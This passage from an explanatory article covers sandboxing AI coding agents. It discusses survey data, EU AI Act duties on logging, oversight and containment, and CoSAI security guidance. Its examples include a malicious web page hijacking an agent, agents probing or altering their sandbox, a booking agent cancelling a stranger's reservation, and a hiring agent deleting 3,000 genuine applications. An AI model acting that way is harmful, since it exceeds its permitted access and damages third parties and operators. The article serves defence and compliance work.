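Prasakis found the respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third of them worked in security and most were engineers. Such people probably use sandboxes more than other developers do, so sandbox use among all users of coding agents could well be lower.

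The answers also suggest why some people don't use a sandbox. Of the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. These problems arise because a sandbox cuts the agent off from the files, connections and logins on the developer's machine. Better design can still reduce them. Of the 26 current users, 9 reported no significant difficulty.

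Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort. A sandbox that is easier to use might persuade some of the 9, but the 21 would probably start using one only if it came switched on with their agent or their employer required it.

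## What do law and security guidance require, and of whom?

An employer can require developers to use a sandbox, and so could a law. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for certain AI systems, but none of its main articles on logging, oversight and security requires anyone to put an agent in a sandbox.

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines alongside the logging rule. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The deployer is usually the agent's operator.

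The duties discussed here apply only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent that fixes a failing test usually falls outside these categories, so the Act would not require a log in the installer example.

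### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the European Union's high-risk rules, which were due to become enforceable on 2 August 2026. Zhang gave that earlier date in February 2026, when it was still correct. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

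Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for agents, because their developers change them often.

Zhang also gives the maximum fine as 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. Under the Act, that maximum applies only to prohibited practices. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is 3% or €15 million.

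### Logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system and help the provider and the deployer monitor it.

Article 12 sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not list tool calls, files or network connections among the events to log. It also does not mention hash chains or signatures, so an ordinary text file might be enough if it recorded the right events.

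PunkGo's log is much harder to alter unnoticed than a text file, but it leaves out rejected actions, which could reveal a risk. An operator using PunkGo with a high-risk system would probably need Zhang's optional extension for logging rejected actions.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, and such logs may not show them. This is a good reason to keep richer records, but a less convincing reading of the law. Article 12 requires logs to name the people who checked a result only for biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend a similar rule for every system.

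The provider must build logging into the system, and whoever controls the logs must keep them. Providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty for logs under theirs. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A deployer that runs the agent on its own servers will usually hold the logs. If the provider runs everything, both may have some control, and a deployer that can should be careful about deleting a session's history.

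### What the Act implies about containment

Article 14 requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to override or reverse the system's output and to use a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". A stop button limits how long harm continues, but it cannot recover a key that an install hook sent out in the first second.

Zhang claims that PunkGo lets individuals comply with Articles 12 and 14 on their own. The claim about Article 14 is doubtful because PunkGo can hold the record of a command for approval but cannot stop the command itself.

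The Act comes closest to describing a sandbox in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The recital, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. A sandbox outside the agent's control fits this description, but an instruction in the agent's prompt does not. A recital helps people interpret the Act but does not create a duty by itself.

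The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. It mentions backup plans, poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, but not isolation.

Most of Article 15 concerns protecting the AI system from attackers, while a sandbox mainly protects everything else from the AI system. These aims overlap when a malicious web page takes control of an agent, because a sandbox limits what the attacker can then do. A provider could reasonably conclude that a high-risk agent needs a sandbox to satisfy Article 15 or the Act's separate duty to manage risks, but another could argue that different measures are enough.

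The 2026 amendments also let some providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. For those providers, the practical requirements will come mostly from that law.

Containment could become a firmer duty through the provider's instructions, which deployers must take technical and organisational measures to follow. If the instructions for a high-risk agent require a microVM with no open internet connection, a deployer who runs the agent on an ordinary laptop breaks the Act. This depends on the provider writing such an instruction, but the European Commission could encourage providers to do so in the guidelines it must issue on these articles.

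The duties divide as follows:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Creating logs | Build automatic logging into the system | Use the system as instructed |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, if it controls them | At least six months, if it controls them |
| Human oversight | Make it possible to intervene and stop the system | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
| Security | Design the system to resist faults and attacks | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
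| Problems | Correct the system | Suspend use if the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents |
| Containment | Not named, but possibly necessary for security | Not named, but binding if the instructions require it |

The Act uses "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each EU country must have one by 2 August 2027. Joining one does not by itself restrict what an agent can reach on a computer.

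### An agent at home

Zhang argues that someone who runs an agent on personal hardware "simultaneously serves as provider, deployer, and overseer". The Act's definitions do not support this for most home users.

Someone who downloads an agent to organise family photographs is not its provider, because they did not develop it or put it into service under their own name. They are not a deployer either, because the use is personal. They may well watch what the agent does, but the Act does not require them to, because the duty to assign people to oversee high-risk systems falls on deployers.

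A hobbyist who builds their own agent could arguably be a provider, because the definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. This would rarely matter, because an agent that sorts photographs is not high-risk.

The claim is stronger for someone who is self-employed. A recruiter who works from home, builds an agent to rank job applicants and uses it for clients could be both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. This depends on the use being professional, not on where the computer is.

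Zhang notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a household exemption. But the paper calls home users deployers without applying the AI Act's similar exception for personal use. Home users may still want a history of what an agent did, which PunkGo can help provide, but for them the Right to History is a proposed new right rather than a way to meet an existing legal duty.

### Security guidance

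Security guidance is much more specific about containment, but it is usually voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, so it does not by itself require logging. Zhang nevertheless groups it with rules that have begun to mandate logging.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives direct advice on sandboxes. CoSAI (2026) addresses security professionals and others who deploy agents, and tells them to enforce isolation from outside the agent. Its recommendations include:

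- The operating system should enforce limits on files and network access. Workloads that need more protection should use gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker.
- The operator should treat every permitted connection as a possible leak, including the connection to the model.
- A proxy should add credentials to requests so that the agent never holds them. Credentials should expire quickly and cover only one task.
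- Every tool call, file access, network request and new process should pass through a policy check that the agent cannot alter.
- Before each run, software should test that the sandbox blocks what it is supposed to block.

The last item takes little effort and is easy to neglect. It might have caught the configuration mistake that left Anthropic's supposedly isolated test agents connected to the internet.

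Part of this guidance draws on CoSAI's work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For developers who run agents on their own machines, CoSAI considers an operating-system sandbox the practical minimum. gVisor's developers have shown that Docker can run inside gVisor, although CoSAI's advice rules this out.

CoSAI also wants sandboxes to "fail loudly" by alerting an operator when an agent repeatedly tries to open forbidden files, reach blocked sites or change its sandbox's settings. In the installer example, the developer would then learn that the hook had tried and failed to send data, and could remove the package before a colleague installed it.

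CoSAI also recommends keeping logs out of the agent's reach and adding hash chains, a signature on each record and independently published checkpoints, so that readers don't have to trust whoever stores the log. This is much more than Article 12 requires.

Narasimha gives similar advice to teams that run agents on Kubernetes, but as an independent researcher, not for an official body. The proposal assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It recommends sending changes through a review process that people can reverse, and recording the user's identity with the agent's so that investigators can tell who requested an action. It also puts some rules in the system that the agent is trying to change. For example, the cluster can block a deletion even if the agent has bypassed every earlier check. Narasimha has not yet measured how well the complete design works.

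Sandboxes cannot enforce every limit that matters. CoSAI describes an agent that was booking a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent stayed inside its sandbox and used an interface it was allowed to use, but the gym's software did not check whose booking the agent was cancelling. Preventing this requires permissions that specify whose data an agent may change, as well as which services it may contact.

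### An open-source agent in a rented sandbox

Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment company uses an open-source agent to rank job applicants for its customers. The agent runs in a microVM rented from a sandbox company. The agent has to update one customer's database, so the recruitment company gives it a login that also lets it delete records. While removing duplicates, the agent deletes 3,000 genuine applications. The microVM works correctly throughout.

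Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The recruitment company is the deployer and may also be the provider. If the open-source project released a general-purpose agent and the company turned it into a hiring tool, Article 25 of the Act transfers the provider's duties to the company. The project would then have to help the company, for example by explaining known faults, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

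As provider, the recruitment company therefore had to make sure the agent could record relevant events, and as deployer it had to keep the logs it controlled for at least six months. If it stored the only copy inside the microVM and deleted both after the job, it would struggle to argue that it had no control over the log.

Supplying the microVM does not make the sandbox company the provider or deployer of the hiring system, but the company may have useful network records. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The recruitment company should use this agreement to secure access to the network records. Free, open-source tools are exempt from the requirement, but a paid sandbox service probably isn't, even if it runs on open-source Firecracker.

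The recruitment company was also responsible for limiting what the database login could do, which was the boundary that failed. A login that could add and edit records but not delete them would have prevented this loss. A stronger microVM would not have helped, because the agent needed to reach the database. The customer controlled the database, so it could also have insisted on such a login.

The sandbox company owed whatever isolation its contract promised. It would bear much more responsibility if the agent had escaped through a flaw the company had neglected to fix and had then damaged another customer's files.

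If the agent was only tidying old invoices, the high-risk rules would not apply, and the recruitment company's duties to keep a log and limit the agent would come mainly from its contract with the customer and from other laws. For instance, if the invoices contained personal data, the GDPR would require appropriate security and would treat accidental deletion as a data breach.

A fine under the AI Act would not compensate the customer in either case. Contracts and national liability law would determine who pays, and the log could be important evidence of whether the agent, the login or the sandbox was at fault.
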